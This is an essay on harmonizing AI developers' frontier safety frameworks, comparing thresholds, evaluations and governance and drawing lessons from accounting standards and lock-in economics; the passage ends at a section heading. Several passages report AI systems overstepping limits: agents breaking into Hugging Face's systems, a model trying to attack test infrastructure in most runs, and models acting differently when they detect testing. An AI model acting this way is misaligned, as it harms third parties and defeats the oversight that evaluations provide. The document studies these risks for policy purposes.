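# Will Early Voluntary AI Safety Frameworks Resist Harmonization? Lessons from Accounting Standards

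## What are frontier safety frameworks, and what would harmonizing them mean?

A frontier safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes about its most capable models. The developer lists the severe risks it watches for, explains how it tests for them, and commits to steps it will take if a test shows danger. Companies began writing these frameworks in 2023 without a common standard. The longer each company builds on its own version, the harder introducing one may become. Accounting has faced the same problem. Countries long had different rules for company accounts, and the effort to unify those rules succeeded in some places and stalled in others.

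The problem matters more now that governments have begun to write frameworks into law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes three cases. Since January 1, 2026, California has required every large frontier developer to publish a framework and follow it. New York passed a similar law in December 2025, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to a comparable document. California and the EU both let developers define their own thresholds. A regulator could therefore have to enforce a dozen different frameworks, and one company could release a model that another company's framework would block.

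### The parts of a framework

Frameworks differ in layout, but most have five main parts: risk domains, capability thresholds, evaluation protocols, safeguards and internal governance. OpenAI's rules on cyberattacks show how the parts fit together, because one of its models crossed the highest cyberattack threshold in 2026.

Risk domains are the areas of ability that a developer considers dangerous enough to track. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. A danger must meet five criteria to be included. There must be a plausible path to harm, and the company must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also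 be impossible to cause with older tools, and it must either be immediate or have no feasible remedy. Similar domains are the most common across the industry, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research group METR.

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has two for each domain, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Neither condition includes a score, so someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how strong a defense has to be.

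The evaluation protocol supplies the evidence for that decision. It covers the tasks testers set, the tools and number of attempts they allow the model, whether they switch off its safeguards, and how they score the results. Testers generally try to get the model to perform as well as it can, since a test that underestimates its abilities can make a dangerous model look safe.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of internal tests, the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the testing that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model has to build working attacks from known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious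 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra far outperformed the company's previous model on these, and it found and used two undisclosed flaws in the process. In sessions led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, based on the evidence as a whole rather than any single score.

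At this level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI responded more gradually. In August it paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules, and it began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It had already stopped some training runs for two weeks after a separate incident, in which agents built on other models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It held some larger runs back until August 28. It also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

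OpenAI released the model on September 3 (*Safety overview*, 2026), less than four weeks after the first warning. It planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first. The new monitoring has an overhead of about 20% of computing power, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Internal governance determines who makes these decisions. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI committed to having government agencies and outside safety organizations test Astra, but it still made the decision itself. The company wrote the threshold, ran the tests, found that the model had crossed the threshold, and judged its own safeguards adequate.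 It can also change the rules, and in August Constantin reported that it was rewriting the framework.

### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. The first version defined a series of "AI Safety Levels", each with the protections needed for models of a given ability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the protections for the next level in place before reaching it. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023.

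Governments then turned a practice of a few companies into an expectation for the industry. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from 16 companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Four more joined later. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, sets out the terms. Each company would publish a framework, name the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable", and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The companies therefore agreed on a type of document and a deadline, but each could decide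 for itself what was intolerable.

The number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment commissioned by governments (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025). METR's December 2025 list consists of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Twelve is best treated as a minimum, because the list omits a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released in July 2025 as a model for other developers, and it predates the California requirement.

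The documents are similar partly because companies have borrowed from their rivals. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI credits Meta for part of its criteria for choosing risk domains and notes that its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. The documents also change often. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026, five of them since February.

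The February version was a full rewrite. Anthropic had previously committed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and declines to promise the second part unilaterally. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It concludes that outside bodies should probably judge the safety case of every relevant developer, and that countries should try to harmonize their rules, including their standards of evidence. Anthropic has an obvious interest in relaxing its own promises, but the underlying point still holds because the risk depends on every developer and a framework binds only the company that wrote it.

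### What an accounting standard does

An accounting standard sets rules for how a company turns events into figures. Suppose a wine merchant buys a case for $100 in January and an identical case for $140 in June, then sells one for $200. The profit is $100 if the merchant counts the older case as the one sold and $60 if the merchant counts the newer one, even though the business is the same. A standard specifies which methods a company may use and what it must disclose about its choice, so that investors can compare merchants.

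Two private boards write most of the accounting standards that matter for listed companies. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes US generally accepted accounting principles (US GAAP), which American listed companies use. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which listed companies in most other jurisdictions use. US GAAP would let the wine merchant count either the oldest or the newest goods as sold first, while IFRS forbids counting the newest first.

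Neither board can compel anyone to follow its rules. In the United States, a federal agency called the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decides which accounting rules listed companies must follow. The SEC is an example of an endorsing authority, a public body whose acceptance of a standard gives that standard practical force.

### Five routes to a common standard

People often use "harmonization" for any move toward common rules, but accountants and regulators have tried several quite different ways of getting there. A simple example from AI testing helps to distinguish them.

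Two hypothetical developers, Northern and Southern, both test whether a model can break into a practice computer network, and both treat one successful break-in as crossing the threshold. Northern gives the model ten attempts and Southern gives it one. If the model succeeds in one attempt out of ten on average, and the attempts are independent, Northern has a 65% chance of detecting the danger (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65) and Southern has a 10% chance. Their findings will often differ even though their thresholds have identical wording.

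Harmonization, in the narrow sense, means that companies agree on a common minimum and a common way to measure it, but can still set stricter rules of their own. For example, the two developers might agree to run at least five attempts, on the same networks and with the same scoring, and to publish the share that succeeded. Southern would have to do more testing than before, while Northern could keep its ten attempts.

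In convergence, both sides gradually change their own rules until the rules match. Southern raises its number of attempts to three and later to six, while Northern lowers its number to eight and then six. Each can still change its own rules, so the two sets can come to differ again.

Adoption is more abrupt. Southern replaces its own rule with Northern's ten-attempt rule, unchanged. This produces a single rule quickly, but Southern gives up control over the test and may have little say in how Northern changes it later.

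Mutual recognition leaves both rules unchanged. A regulator that normally expects ten attempts accepts Southern's one, and Southern's regulator accepts Northern's test. Southern saves the cost of a second test, but its own test still misses the danger nine times out of ten.

With reconciliation, Southern also keeps its own rule, but it adds a statement of what the result would have been under Northern's. It has to run the other nine attempts to write that statement, so it saves little or no testing compared with adoption, but it keeps the right to act on its own result. A May 2026 document from OpenAI is somewhat similar. It explains how the company's practices line up with California's law and the EU's Code, while its older framework remains the basis for its decisions (OpenAI, 2026). However, the document matches practices to legal requirements and does not convert test results from one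 standard to another.

### Four layers that a standard could unify

Any of these routes could cover all or part of a framework. A framework can be divided into four layers: vocabulary, measurement, thresholds and required responses.

Vocabulary is the easiest part to unify. "Critical" is the higher of two levels at OpenAI and the highest of four at Microsoft, while Google DeepMind uses the word for its capability thresholds in general. Shared definitions would reduce some confusion for readers without requiring any company to change its testing or other practices.

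Measurement covers the evaluation protocol and is the only layer on which Northern and Southern disagree. Many frameworks contain little about it. METR found that all 12 companies describe safeguards for deployment, but only seven say they intend to test in a way that avoids underestimating what a model can do.

Thresholds are separate from measures, because two companies can run the same test, get the same result and still disagree about how much danger is too much. A common measure would be useful even then, since outsiders could see that one company tolerates a level of danger that another does not. A common threshold without a common measure achieves much less, as Northern and Southern show.

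Required responses are the steps that must follow when a model crosses a threshold, such as tighter security, limits on access or a halt. Eight of the 12 frameworks in METR's survey include conditions for halting development. Accounting offers less guidance on this layer than on the others because its standards cover how a company reports a loss, while managers, lenders and shareholders decide how to respond, such as whether to close a factory.

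Harmonization in the narrow sense would mainly standardize measurement and set only a minimum for thresholds and responses. There are good reasons not to rush even that. The latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that policymakers who act too early can entrench measures that do not work. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Tests also quickly become too easy. A standard that had named ExploitBench as its test of dangerous cyber ability would have needed a harder test by September 2026, when OpenAI reported Astra's perfect score.

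## How far apart are the companies' thresholds and tests?

The frameworks follow a similar outline but differ in many details that determine whether a company can release a model. Three studies from late 2025 compare the documents as a whole. A July 2026 paper tries to convert the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind into common units.

### Comparisons of whole frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts how many of 12 companies' policies include each of nine elements. All 12 describe some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eleven commit to protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Nine state when or how often they will test, and nine include conditions for halting a release. Nine also have capability thresholds, while Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA have none.

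A count like this treats two policies as alike if both have a threshold, whatever the threshold is. It leaves out differences in how companies describe potential attackers, which appear in METR's excerpts on biological weapons. Microsoft describes someone with a science or engineering education as "medium-skilled". Anthropic's policy at the time gave an undergraduate degree in those subjects as an example of a "basic" technical background, and OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant background as a "novice". The three companies seem to have roughly the same person in mind, but a reader who compared only the labels would think Microsoft was worried about a more expert attacker.

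In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The team worked at SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, and took its criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for dangers that were not already on their lists. On loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system, companies typically described research plans instead of safeguards. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was 0%.

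These scores measure each company's distance from an ideal, so two companies with 18% may have little in common. They also cover only what companies have written down, and the scoring involved judgment. Still, a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, while Anthropic, the leader, scored 34%. Other companies must therefore have stronger commitments than Anthropic on criteria worth at least 20 points. The gap is widest in governance, where the best existing commitments together would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. In risk analysis, the best commitments together would score only 39%. A common standard for governance could therefore take much of its text from commitments that some company has already made, while one for risk analysis would need a lot of new work.

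*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five of the frameworks with general standards for managing risk, such as ISO 31000 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Under those standards, an organization judges a risk by its likelihood and severity and has to justify the level it accepts. The AI frameworks usually set a level of model ability instead, often without explaining why the company chose that level or how a test result translates into likelihood or severity. But the general standards rarely mention outside testing of models, which some frameworks provide for, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years.

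The five companies also assign responsibility differently. Anthropic gives much of it to one named officer, who makes some decisions with the chief executive, while OpenAI relies on an advisory group. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that corporate structure may explain some of this variation, since AI is the main product of Anthropic and OpenAI but one business among many at Google, Microsoft and Meta.

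### The current thresholds

All three studies predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, which changed one of the most important entries. METR had listed cyberattacks among the dangers covered by the earlier policy, which said they could pose serious risks but that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. The rewrite dropped cyberattacks as a category, although Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities.

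Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set out how the three leading companies word their thresholds. The table below summarizes them, using Anthropic's policy and Google DeepMind's framework as they stood in April 2026 and OpenAI's framework of April 2025.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | **High:** automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. **Critical:** does this for unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
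| Biological and chemical weapons | **Lower:** significantly helps people with basic technical training to produce known weapons. **Upper:** significantly helps expert-backed teams to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | **High:** helps novices create known threats. **Critical:** helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | **Tracked:** helps actors with low to medium resources, with a material risk of significant harm. **Critical:** gives them enough help to add expected harm at severe scale |
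| AI research | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | A generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | **Acceleration:** progress speeds up "substantially" from historical rates. **Automation:** AI can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at similar cost |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the cyber wording that Anterola and colleagues quoted from the previous version. It adds the lower "tracked" level for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not for cyberattacks. OpenAI's wording may soon change, since a rewrite was under way in August.

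OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers California's and the EU's rules, reuses the older framework's High and Critical wording for cyberattacks as Tiers 2 and 3. However, it defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the older framework's thousands of casualties. Because the same company has attached the same thresholds to two very different amounts of harm, readers cannot tell from a description of a model's capabilities how much harm its developer is trying to prevent.

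The cyber thresholds differ in kind as well as in level. OpenAI's depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would add compared with a world without generative AI. Once testers establish that a model can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended company networks, it meets OpenAI's High threshold. To apply Google DeepMind's threshold, they must also estimate what attackers would achieve with the model. If defenders use similar models to fix flaws quickly, or if few criminals have the means to profit from more break-ins, the added harm may stay below a severe level. The model would then meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, even if both companies had run identical tests and applied their own rules correctly.

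Conversely, a model that can write convincing fraudulent emails but cannot break into a hardened network could still cause severe total harm if criminals used it millions of times.

Two releases in April 2026 show how a missing threshold affects what a company is obliged to do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on a simulated corporate network called TLO, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model as High, added safeguards and started a program of trusted access. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the model's cyber abilities triggered no requirements under it. Anthropic could still take precautions voluntarily.

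### Translating ability into expected harm

To compare such different thresholds, Anterola and colleagues convert both kinds into expected harm. For one type of attack, this is the number of attempts in a year (N), times the chance that an attempt succeeds (P), times the average harm from a success (h). The harm that AI adds is the total with AI minus the baseline without it. The authors then multiply the result by an exposure factor (s), which reflects how the developer releases the model:

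Added harm = s × [(N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)]

The exposure factor is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers. It is higher if anyone can download the weights, because users can then remove the safeguards, and lower if the developer restricts access.

One of the paper's ten types of attack is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals take over a network and demand payment. The authors assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a baseline of $100 billion. They then assume that a model like Mythos Preview leads to 10% more attempts, or 5,000, and use its TLO result to give these a 60% chance of success. The extra attempts cause 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion in harm. The original 50,000 attempts are unchanged, so they cancel out when the baseline is subtracted.

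The added harm with public access is therefore $12 billion. Releasing the weights doubles it to $24 billion. Filters on harmful requests reduce it to $6.6 billion, and limiting access to vetted customers reduces it to about $108 million.

Anterola and colleagues describe these figures as their own illustrative estimates and warn against using them for release decisions. Their main outside source is Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), which estimates about $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, with a likely range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose the baseline figures for each type of attack so that they would add up to $500 billion. The exposure factors have no source.

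Small changes to the risk model greatly change the estimated harm. When the authors multiplied the chances of success for each phase of an attack, they got 8.4% instead of 60%, a conflict they leave unresolved. With 8.4%, the added harm falls to about $1.7 billion. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attacks to 60%, the added harm would rise to $32 billion. The same AI model, released in the same way, could therefore fall on either side of a $10 billion threshold.

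The total for public release across all ten types of attack is $67.9 billion, about 73% of it from relatively simple crimes such as phishing and email fraud. By the authors' calculation, a model that never completed TLO would still add $49.9 billion, so the total depends only weakly on the advanced ability that TLO measures. The total also leaves out the value of AI to defenders. The authors compare it with a $1 billion reference level from California's law, but the law applies that figure to a single incident, not a year's total.

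The finding least affected by these problems is that the way a company releases a model can change the harm by orders of magnitude, whatever the exact total. A common threshold that ignored release conditions would therefore miss much of the risk. To bring the paper's central estimate below $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. Outsiders could check whether it had done so only with data on how often attackers get past identity checks, monitoring and other safeguards.

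The paper bases its proposed cyber minimum on the test instead of the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete TLO at all, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) and a fixed software setup. To avoid a decision that depends on one lucky run, the paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. With the type of interval it uses, however, a single success always meets that condition, so the number of runs matters a great deal, as it did for Northern and Southern. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten runs and a 92% chance in 50. The paper says that testers should fix the number of runs in advance but does not specify it.

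Models would also reach this minimum later than OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. That model, GPT-5.3 Codex, was released the same month and failed to complete TLO in any of ten attempts. No model succeeded until April. This gap is compatible with harmonization, but it shows how much a common minimum could leave to individual companies. The proposal also includes higher levels for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets. Those levels matter more now that OpenAI has rated Astra as Critical, a cybersecurity level with no equivalent at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

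### Why biology has no usable minimum

The lower thresholds for biological weapons look easier to unify, because all three companies describe substantial help to people with limited skills or resources. But the companies have reached different verdicts using similar wording. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as over its threshold in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 that August. Both described this as a precaution, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence. In November, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. The models may have differed in ability, but the companies may also have required different amounts of evidence. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had reached it.

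Expected harm cannot settle the matter, because there is almost no data to calibrate it. Researchers can compare estimates of cybercrime with incident records, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has observed a normal number of attempts, a success rate or a typical amount of harm. Anterola and colleagues could ask experts for estimates, but no one could check the answers against events.

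Most existing tests also measure the wrong part of the problem, because they cover planning and related knowledge, where AI already does well. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge, leading models score about 52%, compared with about 22% for experts. The paper divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and an attacker has to succeed at all of them. If someone has an 80% chance of making a sound plan and a 1% chance of carrying out the physical work, a model that makes the plan perfect raises the chance of doing both only from 0.8% to 1%. No test in the paper's list specifically measures whether a model helps with delivery.

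Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering the whole process. Participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio was 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. Outsiders also cannot repeat the trials.

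The paper therefore ends by specifying a future minimum. It would apply if expert estimates showed that a model substantially raised the overall chance of success, for example by doubling it, and that the increase came from the physical and practical stages. Those estimates do not exist yet. Waiting for them is risky because laboratory automation and specialized biological software may be weakening the barriers that currently make help with planning less dangerous.

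The companies could not align their thresholds by agreeing to copy one text, because the wording may not match the risk it is meant to cover. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the report published with the model, Anthropic wrote that many models already met its upper biological threshold if it was read literally, but that this reading did not match the risk it had in mind. It said it would probably revise the wording.

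### A common threshold for AI research

The thresholds for automated AI research are more compatible. Anthropic's applies if progress runs at twice the normal rate, which the paper interprets as lasting a year. OpenAI's applies if progress runs at five times the normal rate for several months. If "several" means three, both amount to 12 extra months of progress (12 × 1 for Anthropic and 3 × 4 for OpenAI). Google DeepMind's threshold uses the word "substantially," which is vague enough to fit either.

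Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum of five times the normal rate of progress for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and compare a company's new model with one it released at least three months earlier.

Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That is about 43.6 points a year, compared with about 16.4 between two older Anthropic models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Progress had therefore sped up by a factor of about 2.7, well below the proposed minimum.

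The pace was still faster than the doubling in Anthropic's own rule. If it continued for a year, and automation was a plausible cause, it would cross Anthropic's threshold, but it would be too slow to cross the common one, however long it lasted. The two rules require the same amount of extra progress only at the exact speeds and periods in the calculation.

The index also cannot show why progress has sped up. A company might just have bought more computing power. The authors argue that faster progress may call for more caution whatever its cause. That is a reasonable case for a speed limit, but it changes what the companies' thresholds were meant to detect. The calculation also looks backward, because nobody can measure how quickly a developer produced a model until the model exists.

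### Why two test scores may not be comparable

TLO is one of the best available tests for comparing companies, because testers have used it on models from more than one of them. Anterola and colleagues collected these results:

| Model | Release | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
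| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The choice of score changes the comparison between the last two models. They average the same number of steps, but Mythos Preview completed the full attack in six of ten attempts, three times as many as the other model. Ten attempts are too few to be confident about that difference. If the two models were equally capable, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six. AISI's first published result for Mythos Preview was three of ten, and the six came from a later evaluation.

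Test results also depend on how much computing a model is allowed to use. GPT-4o's average comes from runs with 10 million tokens, while the other models had 100 million. The larger budget improved results by as much as 59%, and the testers saw no sign of a plateau. A company that tested with a small budget could report that its model was below a threshold without saying anything false.

Two tests can share a name but measure different things. CyberGym asks models to reproduce real software flaws. The best success rate in the CyberGym paper is about 20% on the full set of 1,507 tasks. OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5, but it used a subset of the tasks and its own software for running the model. Some of the difference is probably due to a better model, but the scores alone do not show how much.

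Test results also depend on which safeguards are active. OpenAI published results for Astra's cyber abilities using the access given through Daybreak Blue, its program for defensive security work, rather than the settings ordinary users have. That makes sense for finding out what a model could do in the wrong hands. In a separate test, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. These figures do not measure how often the released product would misbehave, and a reader could not fairly compare them with another company's results from tests with every safeguard active.

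Some comparisons are impossible because companies use different tests. Anterola and colleagues assessed seven biological measures and describe only one, the Virology Capabilities Test, as in use at both OpenAI and Anthropic. For AI research, Google DeepMind may rely on information about its own progress as well as on tests. This makes sense for a company that can see its own research, but it leaves outsiders with little to reproduce.

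Results can also go out of date while a model is still on sale. On September 22, 2026, less than three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI (2026) noted in the model's system card that it had updated some of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and added the new results in an appendix. Publishing both sets of results is good practice, but anyone comparing Astra with another model now has to check which version of the tests each company used. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

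### Which layers are already close

Vocabulary is the closest of the four layers, since the remaining differences are mostly in labels such as "novice" and "critical".

The three leading companies have similar lower thresholds for biological weapons and broadly compatible ones for AI research. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's only threshold describe roughly comparable dangers, but Anthropic has no cybersecurity threshold. The companies agree even less on the most dangerous levels.

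The companies are much further apart on measurement. In cybersecurity, models from more than one company have at least been run on the same test, and regulators could require a fixed budget, setup and number of attempts for that test. In biology, regulators would first need a test that covers more than knowledge and planning.

The required responses also differ widely. OpenAI requires safeguards even during development for a model at its Critical level. When a Google model reaches the cyber threshold, Google DeepMind requires adequate security for its weights, but it requires safeguards against misuse only before external release. If a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards is already public, Google DeepMind may also judge that releasing its own adds little risk. One developer's weak response could then lower the standard for another, even if both had the same threshold and test.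 Google DeepMind also writes that its recommended security levels will work only if the whole field adopts them.

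## What makes an early standard hard to replace?

Companies could remove some of these differences by rewriting a few pages each. But economists who study keyboards, railways and video recorders have found that an early choice can outlast the reasons for it, even where users would prefer another standard. This is called lock-in, and it can happen because each user will switch only if the others do, or because a single user has invested so much in the old standard that replacing it is not worth the money.

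### Increasing returns

Each new user of a standard makes it more valuable to the next, which economists call increasing returns. For example, a railway gets more value from a track gauge when more of the lines it connects to use the same one, as the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* explains. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) finds that when several such technologies compete, the winner can depend on which users happened to choose first. The winner may be worse than a rival even if every user chose rationally. Once it has a firm lead, modest taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it.

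A simple urn game shows why the first few choices matter so much. The urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same color. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from one in two to two in three. The thousandth draw barely changes the odds. In this version, the share of red balls can settle at any level. In a version where the leading color's advantage grows strongly enough, one color eventually fills almost the whole urn, but nobody can know at the start which one.

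In an example of Arthur's, the better technology loses. The first adopter would get a benefit of 10 from technology A or 4 from technology B. A's benefit rises by 1 for every ten people who have adopted it, while B's rises by 3. The first person picks A, and so does everyone after that, because B has no users and is still worth only 4. After 90 adoptions, the next person gets 19 from A, but would have gotten 31 from B if the first 90 people had all picked it.

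### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in comes from *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter by trial and error to stop its metal typebars from jamming, and E. Remington and Sons took on the machine in 1873. QWERTY's position was still weak at the start of the 1880s, when the United States had only about 5,000 machines with the layout. Other inventors soon built typewriters that had no typebars and so did not need QWERTY. Some of these used the "Ideal" keyboard, which had a main row of ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main manufacturers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

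David attributes the persistence of Remington's QWERTY layout to touch typing, which began on that layout in the late 1880s. A typewriter was most productive when its typist had learned its keyboard. As offices bought more QWERTY machines, more typists had a reason to learn QWERTY, which gave offices a reason to buy more of them. Typists could not easily retrain, but manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so they adapted to the typists.

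The skill of thousands of people was therefore more expensive to replace than the machine. A safety framework could be similar, because a company can change the document in an afternoon but would need longer to change the test software and working habits that have developed around it.

### When each company waits for the other

Typists and offices chose a keyboard one after another, but companies with their own frameworks have to decide whether to give them up, and the value of doing so depends on what the other companies do.

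Suppose Northern and Southern, the hypothetical developers from the earlier example, could both switch to a common framework. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them after conversion costs, with Northern's result first.

| | Southern stays | Southern switches |
|---|---|---|
| **Northern stays** | 5, 5 | 5, 2 |
| **Northern switches** | 2, 5 | 6, 6 |

If both companies stay, neither wants to switch alone, because its result would fall from 5 to 2. Once both have switched, going back alone would lower a company's result from 6 to 5. Both outcomes are therefore stable, although both companies prefer the common framework.

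Northern's choice depends on how likely it thinks Southern is to switch. If that probability is p, switching is worth 6p + 2(1 − p) on average, or 2 + 4p. This exceeds 5, the value of staying, only if p is above 75%. If each company is 70% sure the other will switch, both will stay.

Users may fail to switch to a new standard even when switching would benefit them as a group. Economists call this excess inertia. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied a case in which users can only switch gradually. The first to switch suffer disproportionately from being incompatible with everyone else, so the change may never begin. The group may also switch too readily, because those who switch don't have to consider the loss to users who can't. A rush to a new standard therefore doesn't prove that the standard is better.

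In an earlier paper (1985), Farrell and Saloner showed that companies with the same preferences do not get stuck if they know everything about each other. In the two-company game, if Northern switches first, publicly and for good, Southern gets 6 by following and 5 by staying, so it follows. Northern can predict this, so it can safely switch. But switching is risky if Northern does not know what Southern wants. Southern might value the common framework at only 4, in which case it would stay and leave Northern with 2.

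A credible deadline lowers the value of staying. Suppose a regulator announces that any company still using its own framework after a certain date will lose 4, through fines or lost contracts. If the companies are sure the regulator will enforce this, staying is worth only 1. Switching is worth at least 2, so both companies switch, whatever each expects the other to do.

If they see only a 50% chance of enforcement, the expected penalty is 2 and staying is worth 3. Northern then needs to be only 25% sure that Southern will switch. With a 10% chance of enforcement, it needs to be 65% sure, which is not much better than having no deadline. A regulator that has already postponed its deadline twice may have this little credibility.

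Whoever sets the deadline also has to specify which standard to adopt. In a model by Rysman, firms that compete fiercely may back different standards to differentiate themselves, and customers then put off adopting either. A planner can end the delay by eliminating one standard.

A subsidy for the first mover reduces the risk of switching alone. Suppose a public fund promises to pay Northern slightly more than 3 if it switches and Southern does not. Northern can no longer lose by switching. Once Northern switches, Southern follows to get 6 instead of 5, so the fund pays nothing unless it has misjudged Southern. A smaller promise of 2 would still reduce how confident Northern must be that Southern will follow, from 75% to 50%.

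### Costs that do not depend on other users

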